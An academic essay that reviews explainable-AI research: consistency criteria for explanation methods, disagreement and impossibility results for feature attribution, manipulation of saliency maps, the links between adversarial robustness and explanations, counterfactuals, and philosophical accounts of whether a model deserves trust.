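A useless method can pass some of the conditions easily.

| Faulty method | What it can pass | What exposes it |
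|---|---|---|
| Gives the same explanation every time | EMR-1, and ER-1 if another method gives that explanation too | EMR-2 and ER-2 |
| Marks the edges in an image and ignores the model | EMR-1 and EMR-2 on ordinary photographs, since different pictures have different edges | EMR-2 when the model changes and the picture stays the same |
| Gives an adversarial image the same explanation as the original | EMR-1, and EMR-2 on most ordinary pairs | EMR-2 on the adversarial pair, if d′ includes the output |

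The formulas do not cover the case of the edge detector. The local formulas compare two cases under one model, and the global formulas compare explanations of whole models. A saliency map explains one output, so the relevant test keeps the image fixed and changes the network. A formula for this test would compare X(f, z) with X(f′, z), making explicit that the explanation depends on both the model and the case.

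The adversarial pair shows why d′ has to cover the output as well as the input. Suppose a photograph of a mole and an altered copy differ by 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible difference, but the network's probability of cancer rises from 0.02 to 0.97. If d′ compared only the images, the two cases would count as similar and EMR-1 would require similar explanations. A method could then meet the criterion with explanations that hide the fact that a tiny change reversed the diagnosis. If d′ is the larger of the input and output differences, it is 0.95, and EMR-2 requires the explanations to differ.

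With this choice of d′, EMR-2 can wrongly require different explanations. Photographs of two very different moles may both get a probability of 0.02 because both moles have regular edges, but the large difference between the images makes the cases count as clearly different. Schuster and Boge allow d′ to give the input and output differences as two separate numbers. A user could then require similar explanations when both numbers are small and different explanations when the outputs differ, and require neither for the two harmless moles.

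### When the same explanation is right

Schuster and Boge accept that different cases can sometimes deserve the same explanation, and offer a weaker form of EMR-2:

Pr[d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < Δ | d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′] < λ.

With λ at 0.05, the relaxed criterion allows fewer than 5 per cent of clearly different pairs to have explanations closer together than Δ. ER-2 is relaxed in the same way, and both relaxations have global versions.

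This helps only if shared explanations are rare. Suppose the bank's model is a linear formula that adds 0.03 to the risk for every 1,000 euros of debt and subtracts 0.02 for every 1,000 euros of income. A plain gradient gives these two numbers for every applicant. They are exactly right, yet the method fails EMR-2 and, for any λ up to 1, the relaxed version too. A constant explanation is a fault only if it stays constant when the model changes. Tests across models are therefore more informative than tests across cases, where a method's result depends partly on the model. In one comparison by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, LIME and SHAP gave fairly stable explanations of a linear classifier but unstable ones of a neural network.

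The relaxed version can also be too lenient. A random sample of photographs will contain practically no adversarial pairs, so a method that conceals them all can still stay below 5 per cent. Schuster and Boge don't specify in their formulas how to draw the pairs, but they do suggest letting λ vary between regions. A user could set it close to zero for pairs with nearly identical inputs and very different outputs.

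### Who chooses the distances and tolerances

With a tolerance of 0.15 instead of 0.25, SHAP and LIME would have disagreed about the poor applicant. If d had compared only the order of the features, they would have agreed perfectly, since both ranked income above debts and debts above age.

The suspicious match with the rich applicant may also result from the chosen distance, because it compares shares that ignore whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. Income raises the poor applicant's risk but lowers the rich applicant's. If the rich applicant's income and debt shares are negative, LIME's result for her is (−0.55, −0.35, 0.1), and its distance from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is 1.8 instead of 0.1. In that case, LIME did distinguish between the applicants, but the conversion into shares dropped the signs that showed the difference.

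The conversion φ can create agreement too. For the applicant in the opening section, SHAP attributed 0.25 to income and 0.15 to debts, while LIME's formula gave 0.02 per 1,000 euros of income and 0.03 per 1,000 euros of debt. Suppose she earns 12,500 euros less than the average applicant and owes 5,000 euros more. Multiplying LIME's numbers by these differences gives 0.25 and 0.15, the same values as SHAP's. This conversion is reasonable, but someone who chooses φ after seeing the results could make almost any two explanations agree. Schuster and Boge call the choice of φ non-trivial and suggest a suitable one usually exists. They cite Shap-CAM, which turns Shapley values into heat maps.

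The measure D of the difference between models raises a similar problem. The two staircase formulas in the opening section compute identical outputs in different ways. If D compares only outputs, they count as the same model, so global EMR-1 would require similar explanations even from a method that is supposed to describe their inner workings. Schuster and Boge expect a transformer and a convolutional network (a common design for images) to get different explanations, even if their outputs are nearly the same. They concede that D may sometimes have to take the architecture into account.

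### Whether the methods share a goal

ER applies only to methods with the same goal, and it is hard to say which methods those are. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all approximate the network near an input x₀ by a simpler model, in practice a linear formula. Each method chooses the formula g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

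where f is the network, ξ is a random alteration of the input, ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered input, and E is the average over alterations. The methods differ in the alterations they use, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in what g has to match.

| Method | How it alters the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | The network's slopes |
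| Plain gradient | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | The network's slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a number between 0 and 1 | The network's slopes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | The network's slopes |
| LIME | Switches features off, with most weight on copies close to the original | The network's outputs |
| KernelSHAP, a way of estimating SHAP values | Switches features off, with most weight on copies that keep nearly all or nearly none | The network's outputs |

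At this level of generality the methods have the same goal, but they can disagree even when each is computed exactly. Suppose a model computes x₁² + 6x₂, and the input is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1.5. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero attributes 9 to each feature, while gradient times input attributes 18 to x₁ and 9 to x₂. As shares of the total, these attributions are (0.50, 0.50) and (0.67, 0.33). The distance between them is 0.33, so the methods fail ER-1 with a tolerance of 0.25.

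Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If an explanation fits the network well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where the explanation's error is at least as large as the gap between the network and the best simple model. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

A strict reading of "the same goal" would therefore require methods with the same neighbourhood. But such methods may be too similar for their agreement to mean much. SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, add the same kind of noise, and other researchers have proved that on average they converge to the same explanation, whatever the network is like.

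ER is more useful when read more loosely. If methods with different neighbourhoods agree, the explanation doesn't depend much on the choice of neighbourhood, which is useful to know for a user who isn't sure which one she needs. If they disagree, she has to decide which neighbourhood fits her question before she faults either method.

### Errors that come from shared axioms

Methods that look different can all be wrong at once, because their designers built them to satisfy the same axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as all of the bank's customers. It is linear if, for any model that sums separate functions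 of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

An example with debts as the only feature shows what completeness can hide.

| Debts | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 euros | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 euros | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 22,000 euros | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Average over all customers | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For someone who owes 20,000 euros, completeness requires an attribution of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 under both models. SHAP and integrated gradients give the same attribution if they use the same baseline. But under model B, paying back 2,000 euros would raise her risk.

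Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for most neural networks. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, the class contains a model that behaves that way and receives that value from every complete and linear method. So without further assumptions about the model, using such an attribution to infer whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output may work no better than guessing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a different impossibility result using much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and finds that attributions to whole groups avoid it.

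The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions revealed how small changes to a feature would affect the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method did much better than chance.

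These results weaken ER most when the methods are SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorem doesn't cover agreement between SHAP and LIME, because LIME isn't a complete and linear method. EMR doesn't fully solve the problem either. SHAP gives models A and B the same explanation, which violates the strict form of EMR-2 across models, but an auditor who has only model B would notice only by thinking to build model A.

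She could more easily run model B with debts of 18,000 and 22,000 euros and compare the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying once the user has defined a precise task. It also qualifies Schuster and Boge's claim that consistency is in general the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy. There may be no correct answer against which to check an explanation of why she was refused, but querying the model shows whether it would have given her a lower risk if she had owed 2,000 euros less.

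### The evidence for the criteria

Schuster and Boge's paper is purely conceptual. They classify earlier experiments as violations of the criteria to show that the criteria matter in practice, but some of these classifications need correcting.

Schuster and Boge report the finding that gradient-based methods come closer to satisfying EMR-1 than methods like LIME, and cite a paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on counterfactual explanations. But the finding comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whom Schuster and Boge cite correctly elsewhere.

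They also conclude from Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test that most saliency maps violate global EMR-2, but only the two guided methods failed the test outright. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* more accurately describes the result as applying to some methods.

Kindermans and colleagues' experiment with shifted pixel values counts as a violation of EMR-1 only under a suitable distance measure. By ordinary pixel distance, the original and shifted pictures are far apart, so EMR-1 doesn't apply and EMR-2 even requires different explanations. Schuster and Boge therefore propose a distance measure that ignores the shift. The experiment also used two networks, so the formulas need the same extension as for the edge detector.

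They describe Rudin's husky and flute maps as explanations of two radically different predictions. But the maps explain two class scores for one photograph, and at most one of those classes was the network's prediction. They also count the disagreement between LIME and SHAP as a failure of ER, but Neely and colleagues, who measured that disagreement, warned against concluding that either method was bad.

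Clear failures remain after these corrections, such as that of Guided BackProp on ordinary photographs. But Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the experiments they cite show only that failing the criteria makes explanations less trustworthy. They leave it to future work to measure how strongly passing correlates with correctness, using benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. Researchers could, for example, train many networks on artificial data like the two sensor readings and compare how often passing and failing explanations are correct. They should include pairs of methods that share axioms, since such pairs are the most likely to pass while both methods are wrong.

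## How stable predictions and stable explanations come apart

A model's predictions can be stable while explanations of them are not, and the reverse can also happen. Two small formulas can show this if we take the explanation to be the plain gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input.

The first formula has a single input:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The graph of f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is a straight line with a fine ripple that never strays more than 0.01 from the line. Its gradient is 1 + 10·cos(1000x). Moving x from 0 to about 0.0031 changes the output by only about 0.0031, but the gradient goes from 11 to −9. According to the gradient explanation, increasing x strongly raises the output at 0 but strongly lowers it a tiny distance away.

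The other formula adds up 1,000 inputs after multiplying each by a weight of 1 or −1. Moving every input by 0.01 in the worst direction (up where the weight is 1, down where it is −1) changes the output by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The gradient is the list of weights, so it doesn't change.

### Slope and curvature

When an input moves a given distance, the model's output can change by at most that distance times the largest gradient along the way. The gradient can change by at most the distance times the largest curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. The stability of predictions therefore depends on the size of the gradient, while that of gradient explanations depends on curvature.

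| | Rippled line | Sum of 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient | 11 | 31.6 |
| Largest curvature | 10,000 | 0 |
| Distance moved | 0.0031 | 0.316 |
| Limit on the change in output | 0.035 | 10 |
| Actual change in output | 0.0031 | 10 |
| Limit on the change in gradient | 31 | 0 |
| Actual change in gradient | 20 | 0 |

(For the sum, the size of the gradient and the distance are both Euclidean lengths in 1,000 dimensions, so each contains a factor of √1,000.) The rippled line is steep in places, but it alternates between rising and falling, so the changes mostly cancel out.

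For SHAP and integrated gradients, however, stable explanations do imply stable predictions. Their attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, so if the output changes by 10 and the baseline stays fixed, the attributions must change by at least 10 in total. The explanation can still change while the prediction stays the same, because a rise in one feature's attribution can offset a fall in another's.

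### Choosing what the map will show

Ghorbani and colleagues had moved the bright part of a saliency map from a truck to a cloud. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made whole maps match a picture of their choice. Given a photograph x and a target map t, they searched for an altered photograph x′ that minimises

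‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h gives the explanation map, g gives the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the search penalises a change in the output. In one case, a barely altered photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. In another, the map was a legible sentence stating that someone had manipulated the explanation.

They attacked six explanation methods, using 100 photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically changed by about a thousandth. The methods included PatternAttribution, which had passed Kindermans and colleagues' test with shifted pixels, and Guided BackProp, whose maps had hardly changed when the network's weights were random. A method that passes one test of stability may therefore fail another.

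On a hiking map, the steepest way up is always at right angles to the contour line, so a walker who follows a contour around a sharp ridge stays at the same height while the uphill direction changes. Similarly, all the images that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient but leaves the output unchanged. For example, moving 0.016 along a circular contour with a radius of 0.01 turns the gradient by about 90 degrees.

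Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how much an explanation map can change between inputs that give the same network output. These inputs form a surface, and if the map is the gradient rescaled to length 1, it changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. The proof requires a smooth network, but ordinary networks use the function max(x, 0), which has a corner at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest computing explanations from a copy of the network with rounded corners. In their tests, this restored the original maps of manipulated photographs, and the new maps were harder to attack.

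Smoothing of this kind changes only the explanation. The network that makes the predictions still has its corners, so strictly speaking, the smoothed map describes a different network. If we average the rippled line's gradient over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, as SmoothGrad would, the result lies between 0.89 and 1.11 everywhere. This describes the overall trend well but hides the slope of 11 at zero.

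### Is the method or the model at fault?

Explanations can be unstable because the method is faulty, but a faithful explanation of an erratic model may also have to be erratic. Schuster and Boge warn that a method can overstate how sensitive a model is to minor changes if it gives similar cases very different explanations, and so fails the first half of EMR. The gradient of the rippled line fails in this way but doesn't overstate the model's sensitivity, because the slopes really are 11 and −9.

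One way to find out which is to query the model and compare the results with what the explanation would lead us to expect.

| Starting value of x | Gradient | Increase in x | Expected change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.0031 | −9 | 0.0001 | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |
| 0 | 11 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.0031 | −9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.105 |

For tiny increases, both gradients are right, so the instability comes from the model. For an increase of 0.1, both are badly wrong, and the smoothed gradient of about 1 is nearly right. Whether the method is at fault depends on the size of change that matters to the user, as with the neighbourhoods that Han and colleagues describe.

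Other checks test for instability that can't come from the model, such as LIME's variation between runs on the same input. A researcher can also take a method that is supposed to report slopes and apply it to a model whose slopes are constant, such as the sum of 1,000 inputs. If the results are unstable, the method is at fault. These checks work less well for methods such as Guided BackProp, whose maps don't imply anything definite about how the output would respond to a change.

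Even a gradient that passes every check may describe changes that never happen to real inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that if we fix a function's values on the surface that contains the realistic data, we can still freely choose its slopes at right angles to that surface. The formula w·a + (1 − w)·b from the discussion of the Rashomon effect is a simple example. The models with w = 0.9 and w = 5 make the same predictions for real people, but their gradients, each faithful to its own model, are (0.9, 0.1) and (5, −4).

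### How robust training changes explanations

Although neither kind of stability guarantees the other, training a network to make robust predictions also changes its explanations. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. The ordinary networks' gradient maps looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks, without any smoothing, followed edges and other features that people also notice. Tsipras and colleagues describe these experiments as only exploratory.

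Their theoretical explanation resembles the example of the ears and the tint, but replaces the tint with many features that are almost useless individually. One strong feature gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. There might also be 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random variation of about 1. The average of the weak features gives the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But an adversary can reverse that average by shifting each weak feature by 0.06, just as tiny changes to 1,000 inputs add up to 10 in the formula above. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on this task has at most 19 per cent accuracy under such an attack.

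On CIFAR-10, they measured the cost in accuracy for several limits on how far an attacker may change each colour value:

| Limit, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Ordinary photographs, robust network | Under attack, robust network | Under attack, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The ordinary network classified 92.20 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, over 12 percentage points more than the network trained to resist the largest changes. The RobustBench results show that this gap has since narrowed considerably. With few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy, particularly on handwritten digits.

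Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a more exact link. They define the robustness of a prediction as the distance from the input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. They also define an alignment, which measures how closely the gradient resembles the image:

α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

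For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the alignment between an image and the gradient of the score equals the distance from the image to the nearest one classified differently. Take a two-pixel image (3, 4) and a classifier that outputs "yes" if its score is positive. If the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂, the gradient points in the same direction as the image, and both quantities are 5. If the score is x₁, both are 3. With a constant term, they can differ. If the score is x₁ + 7, the alignment is still 3, but the nearest "no" is 10 away.

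Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on real networks, which they trained to different degrees of robustness by penalising large gradients of the loss. On ImageNet, the more robust networks had a higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, alignment also rose with robustness but then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, they found no visible correlation between the robustness of individual predictions and the alignment of their maps. A doctor who sees a clear map for one patient therefore shouldn't infer that the diagnosis is robust.

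Other research supports a connection but doesn't establish what it is. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports less noisy saliency maps on CIFAR-10 after a different kind of robust training. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead used saliency maps during training and found that this made networks more robust, especially when the maps were finer. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, cautions that claims about robust networks resembling human vision are based mostly on visual inspection of images.

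*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measures how meaningful a network's gradients look instead of relying on human judgment. It uses a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the gradients with a separate estimate of the direction in which an image would become more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. Excessively robust networks trained on small ImageNet pictures lost both accuracy and similarity. So more robustness doesn't always make gradients look more meaningful. At the extreme, a network that ignored its input would be perfectly robust, but its gradient would be zero everywhere.

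### Whether a meaningful look is evidence of faithfulness

A plain gradient map correctly describes how a network's output responds to small changes in its input, whether or not people can make sense of the map. An ordinary network's noisy map is therefore as faithful to that network as a robust network's clear map is to the robust network, and the clarity of the robust network's map is not evidence that it is more faithful. The robust network's map also cannot replace the ordinary network's map, because the two networks use different patterns.

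A clear map can even count against the method that produced it, as when Guided BackProp drew clean outlines for random networks. A faithful map may also look odd. To tell a 3 from an 8, a network has to react to the gaps on the left of the 3, so a correct map might be bright where the picture is empty. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability partly for this reason. If the background pixels are zero, highlighting an empty region can only lower the alignment, even if the missing stroke is what matters. Alignment also depends on how the pixels are coded, for example whether black is 0 or −1.

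Once there are other reasons to trust an explanation method, the look of its maps is more useful as evidence about the model. If a gradient map follows the outline of a dog, the network's output is locally sensitive to that outline, whereas scattered dots may mean that the network relies on patterns people can't see. The look of a map doesn't show whether the patterns the network relies on are suitable for the task. For example, a network that relied on the letters at the edge of an X-ray could have a clear map that highlights those letters.

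### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

For counterfactual explanations, the connection with robustness is closer than for gradients. A refused applicant wants to know which similar applicant the bank's model would have approved. An attacker also looks for a similar input that gets a different answer. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that researchers can find both by choosing x′ to minimise

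d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y),

where x is the original input, f the model, y the desired answer, and λ the weight given to reaching that answer. For one applicant the solution might be a salary 5,000 euros higher and one outstanding loan fewer. It might also be two more pets, which she could simply invent on the form because the bank is unlikely to check.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that they differ in whether the inputs mean something to people, as a salary does to an applicant and the brightness of one pixel doesn't. Freiesleben replies that researchers have designed attacks on models with meaningful inputs, such as those used in lending, and produced intelligible counterfactuals for images.

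According to Freiesleben, adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals mainly in that they must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A classifier that correctly labelled every picture that has a correct label would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For a picture of a 3, there would still be a similar picture that it labels as a 9, but that picture would really show a 9.

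A lesser difference is how close each must be to the original input. An adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes, but a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different answer. Otherwise it may include changes that weren't needed to get that answer. If an explanation told a woman that she would have got the loan had she earned more and been a man, she would think her gender had counted against her, even if a higher salary alone would have been enough.

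An altered input can be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example if it is the closest input that changes the model's output and the model gets it wrong. This fits the results in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, where Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

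Whether an answer is wrong depends on the world, so we can't determine it from the formula or the model. "With two more pets you would have got the loan" may be a faithful explanation of the bank's model, and it is useful to an auditor because it exposes a fault. With images, the closest input that changes the answer usually exposes a fault too. Freiesleben explains that training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a search close to the original tends to end at an image unlike any the network was trained on.

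Some methods therefore look for realistic counterfactuals, such as a 3 that visibly turns into a 9. These are easier to understand, but someone who sees only these may conclude that changing the network's answer takes a whole new stroke, when faint noise would have been enough. Robust training reduces this conflict by changing the network. Tsipras and colleagues let an attacker make large changes to images. When the attack targeted a robust network, the changed images often looked like real members of another class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produced images that looked like noisy versions of the original.

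The distance to the closest counterfactual is what Etmann and colleagues call the robustness of a prediction, if both use the same measure of distance. A counterfactual explanation thus shows how small a change to the input would change the prediction. But a short distance isn't always a fault, and Freiesleben warns against using counterfactuals to measure a model's robustness on tabular data. If the bank refuses an applicant whose estimated risk is 0.51, just above its limit of 0.50, then owing 400 euros less could reasonably change the decision, but having two more pets should not.

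## What each kind of robustness contributes to trust

Trust is an attitude people have, and trustworthiness is a property of what they trust. One can exist without the other, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, where whether people accepted a model depended on which explanation of it they saw. Robustness matters to philosophers because it might be evidence that a model or an explanation deserves trust.

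Relying on a model also differs from believing an explanation of it. A doctor relies on a classifier when its output influences her diagnosis. She believes an explanation when she accepts, for example, that the classifier returned 0.93 because of a cloudy patch in the lower left lung. She might rely on the classifier without believing any explanation of it, much as she uses an MRI scanner without being able to explain how it works. Philosophers disagree about whether such reliance can be justified when nobody has a good explanation of the model.

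### Reliability without explanation

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, raised the problem for computer simulations. To justify a result by checking the calculation, a person would need access to every step and enough time to check them all. For most simulations, no one has either. If justification required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of most of their simulations.

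Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Similarly, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even if she can't follow the computation.

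Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares the results with measurements
- robustness analysis, in Weisberg's sense
- the record of successes and failures of the techniques used
- expert knowledge, which they consider weaker than verification and validation because experts can be idiosyncratic

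Robust results therefore already have a place in reliabilism. Durán and Formanek, for example, describe two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individuals and their contacts, and the other represented travel between populations. The researchers compared the two simulations under the same starting conditions.

Durán and Formanek want people to show that a process is reliable, whereas a traditional reliabilist requires only that it be reliable. For example, a simulation that needs random starting positions is useless if its random number generator is faulty, so a researcher should have reasons for trusting the generator. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* gives a practical reason for the requirement. Errors can have serious moral and legal consequences,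 so people responsible for using a system can't simply assume that its results are correct.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine and argue that explanations are a poor substitute for reliability. Suppose a second program produces a heat map meant to show how a classifier works. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that the map fits the classifier, which raises the same question of trust about the second program. That program may be just as opaque as the classifier, and it may ignore variables that matter.

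The experiments on saliency maps support this suspicion, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that popular methods systematically attribute importance to features that are independent of what the model is supposed to predict. But the argument proves less than it seems to, because a test score also depends on labels, which people produced by fallible methods and which also need checking. Durán and Formanek accept such chains of dependence for their own sources of reliability. An explanation can be part of such a chain too, if somebody has tested the method that produced it.

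### Accuracy that justifies nothing

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) revised the theory for machine learning. Durán now treats reliability as a propensity, not merely a good record. A reliable algorithm would usually give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't arisen yet. Durán groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance, connection to established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the scientific community, such as debate and replication. Good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient.

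Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly, but the AUC measures how well a network ranks people, not the share it classifies correctly. To test their result, Wu and Zhang trained the network on randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not simply memorised the photos. They also changed the network's design, and its performance stayed high.

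Durán still denies that the network's output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang didn't connect their categories to research on either. Their tests also couldn't have detected a shortcut. If the photos of convicted people had come from a different kind of camera, for instance, networks of many designs could have used that difference, and random labels would have destroyed this clue along with every other. A result can therefore be robust to the design of the network and still be irrelevant to the question people use it to answer.

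Emily Sullivan (2022) makes a similar point about scientific understanding in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that understanding is usually limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's opacity. Dermatologists know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they can learn something from an opaque classifier of moles. No comparable research links faces to crime, and a complete description of Wu and Zhang's network wouldn't provide the missing evidence.

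Sullivan's argument applies to both kinds of robustness. Even if fifty networks classify X-rays consistently, and three explanation methods agree that the networks all rely on a certain shadow, a doctor still needs medical evidence that the shadow is related to pneumonia.

### What a test score guarantees

A good test score is the usual evidence that a classifier is reliable. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out when it supports that conclusion. Suppose a hospital tests a finished classifier on N images drawn at random from some source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that the success rate in the test differs from the true accuracy for that source by δ or more. That probability is at most

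2e^(−2Nδ²).

With 1,000 images and a δ of 0.05, the bound is about 1.3 per cent, so the hospital can be fairly confident before the test that the score will be within five points of the true value.

The guarantee holds only if nobody used the test images to choose the classifier. If developers test 100 candidates and keep the best, the simplest correction multiplies the limit by 100, to 135 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Grote and colleagues therefore say that developers can use a test set only once. The common practice of picking the candidate with the lowest test error breaks this rule.

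Testing on a million images from one hospital would make the estimate for that hospital extremely precise, but the formula wouldn't imply anything about another hospital.

Training data provide even less assurance. Classical learning theory can guarantee that accuracy on the training set carries over to new data, but only if developers choose from a limited range of functions. Deep networks are too flexible to meet that condition.

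Robustness tests supply some of the evidence of reliability that an average score lacks. Grote and colleagues report Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process need only be reliable in a local range of circumstances, provided the range is large enough to rule out accidental success. This range resembles the domain in Freiesleben and Grote's definition, and Durán's "appropriate range of cases" needs to be specified in the same way. A hospital that has tested its classifier on scanners A, B and C has evidence of reliability for all three, whereas an average score on images from scanner A gives it no such evidence for B and C.

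Expecting the classifier to work on a fourth scanner is a further inference. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky distinguish between the network's generalisation from examples to new images and people's prediction that the next environment will resemble the ones already tested. The network's success depends on that prediction. They argue that statistical theory can't justify the prediction without circularity, because the theory assumes what people need to establish, that all the data come from one distribution or at least that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed.

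Spelda and Stritecky therefore give up on justifying reliability and look for a strategy that is optimal among those available. They take it from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz and apply it to methods of training models, but it is easier to follow with finished classifiers. Suppose a hospital has m classifiers that estimate the probability of pneumonia, and it later learns each patient's true diagnosis. It scores each estimate between 0 and 1 by how close it came. For the next patient it averages the classifiers' estimates, giving each classifier the weight

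e^(η·s),

where s is the classifier's total score so far and η is a number that shrinks as patients accumulate. After n patients, the average score of this strategy is below that of the best classifier by at most

1.78·√(ln m / n).

With three classifiers and 1,000 patients, the limit is about 0.06. It requires no assumptions about which patients will arrive or how the disease will change.

The guarantee is only relative, however. If a new variant of a virus pulls the best classifier's average score down to 0.60, the hospital knows only that its own average score is at least 0.54. That is a good reason to prefer the strategy to picking a favourite classifier, but it may not be enough to justify treating a patient. The hospital also has to find out the true diagnoses, which is often difficult.

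Grote and colleagues raise a different objection to computational reliabilism. Expert knowledge and a history of use are good evidence only in a field with settled standards, and machine learning tends to unsettle them. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose the very judgment it was supposed to support, about how far a model can be trusted. This objection is more serious for courts than for radiology, because a later test can show that a patient did not have pneumonia, but nobody finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released.

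### Whether a trustworthy model needs explanations

Schuster and Boge reach the opposite conclusion from the reliabilists. Their argument has two premises:

1. A deep learning model is trustworthy only if there are trustworthy explanations of it.
2. An explanation is trustworthy only if the method that produced it satisfies EMR, their consistency criterion for a single method.

It follows that a deep learning model is trustworthy only if some method that satisfies EMR can explain it. Reliabilists reject the upper premise. Schuster and Boge grant that extensive testing makes it less important to understand a model, but object that nobody knows when the tests are numerous and varied enough. They also think adversarial examples and networks that rely on shortcuts give us reason to want to know what a model does.

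These are good reasons for wanting an explanation, but they don't show that trust is impossible without one. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Durán and Jongsma mainly claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, yet they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. Taken literally, the second claim comes close to accepting Schuster and Boge's premise. Durán and Jongsma's wider argument makes more sense if explanations are one of several useful indicators of reliability.

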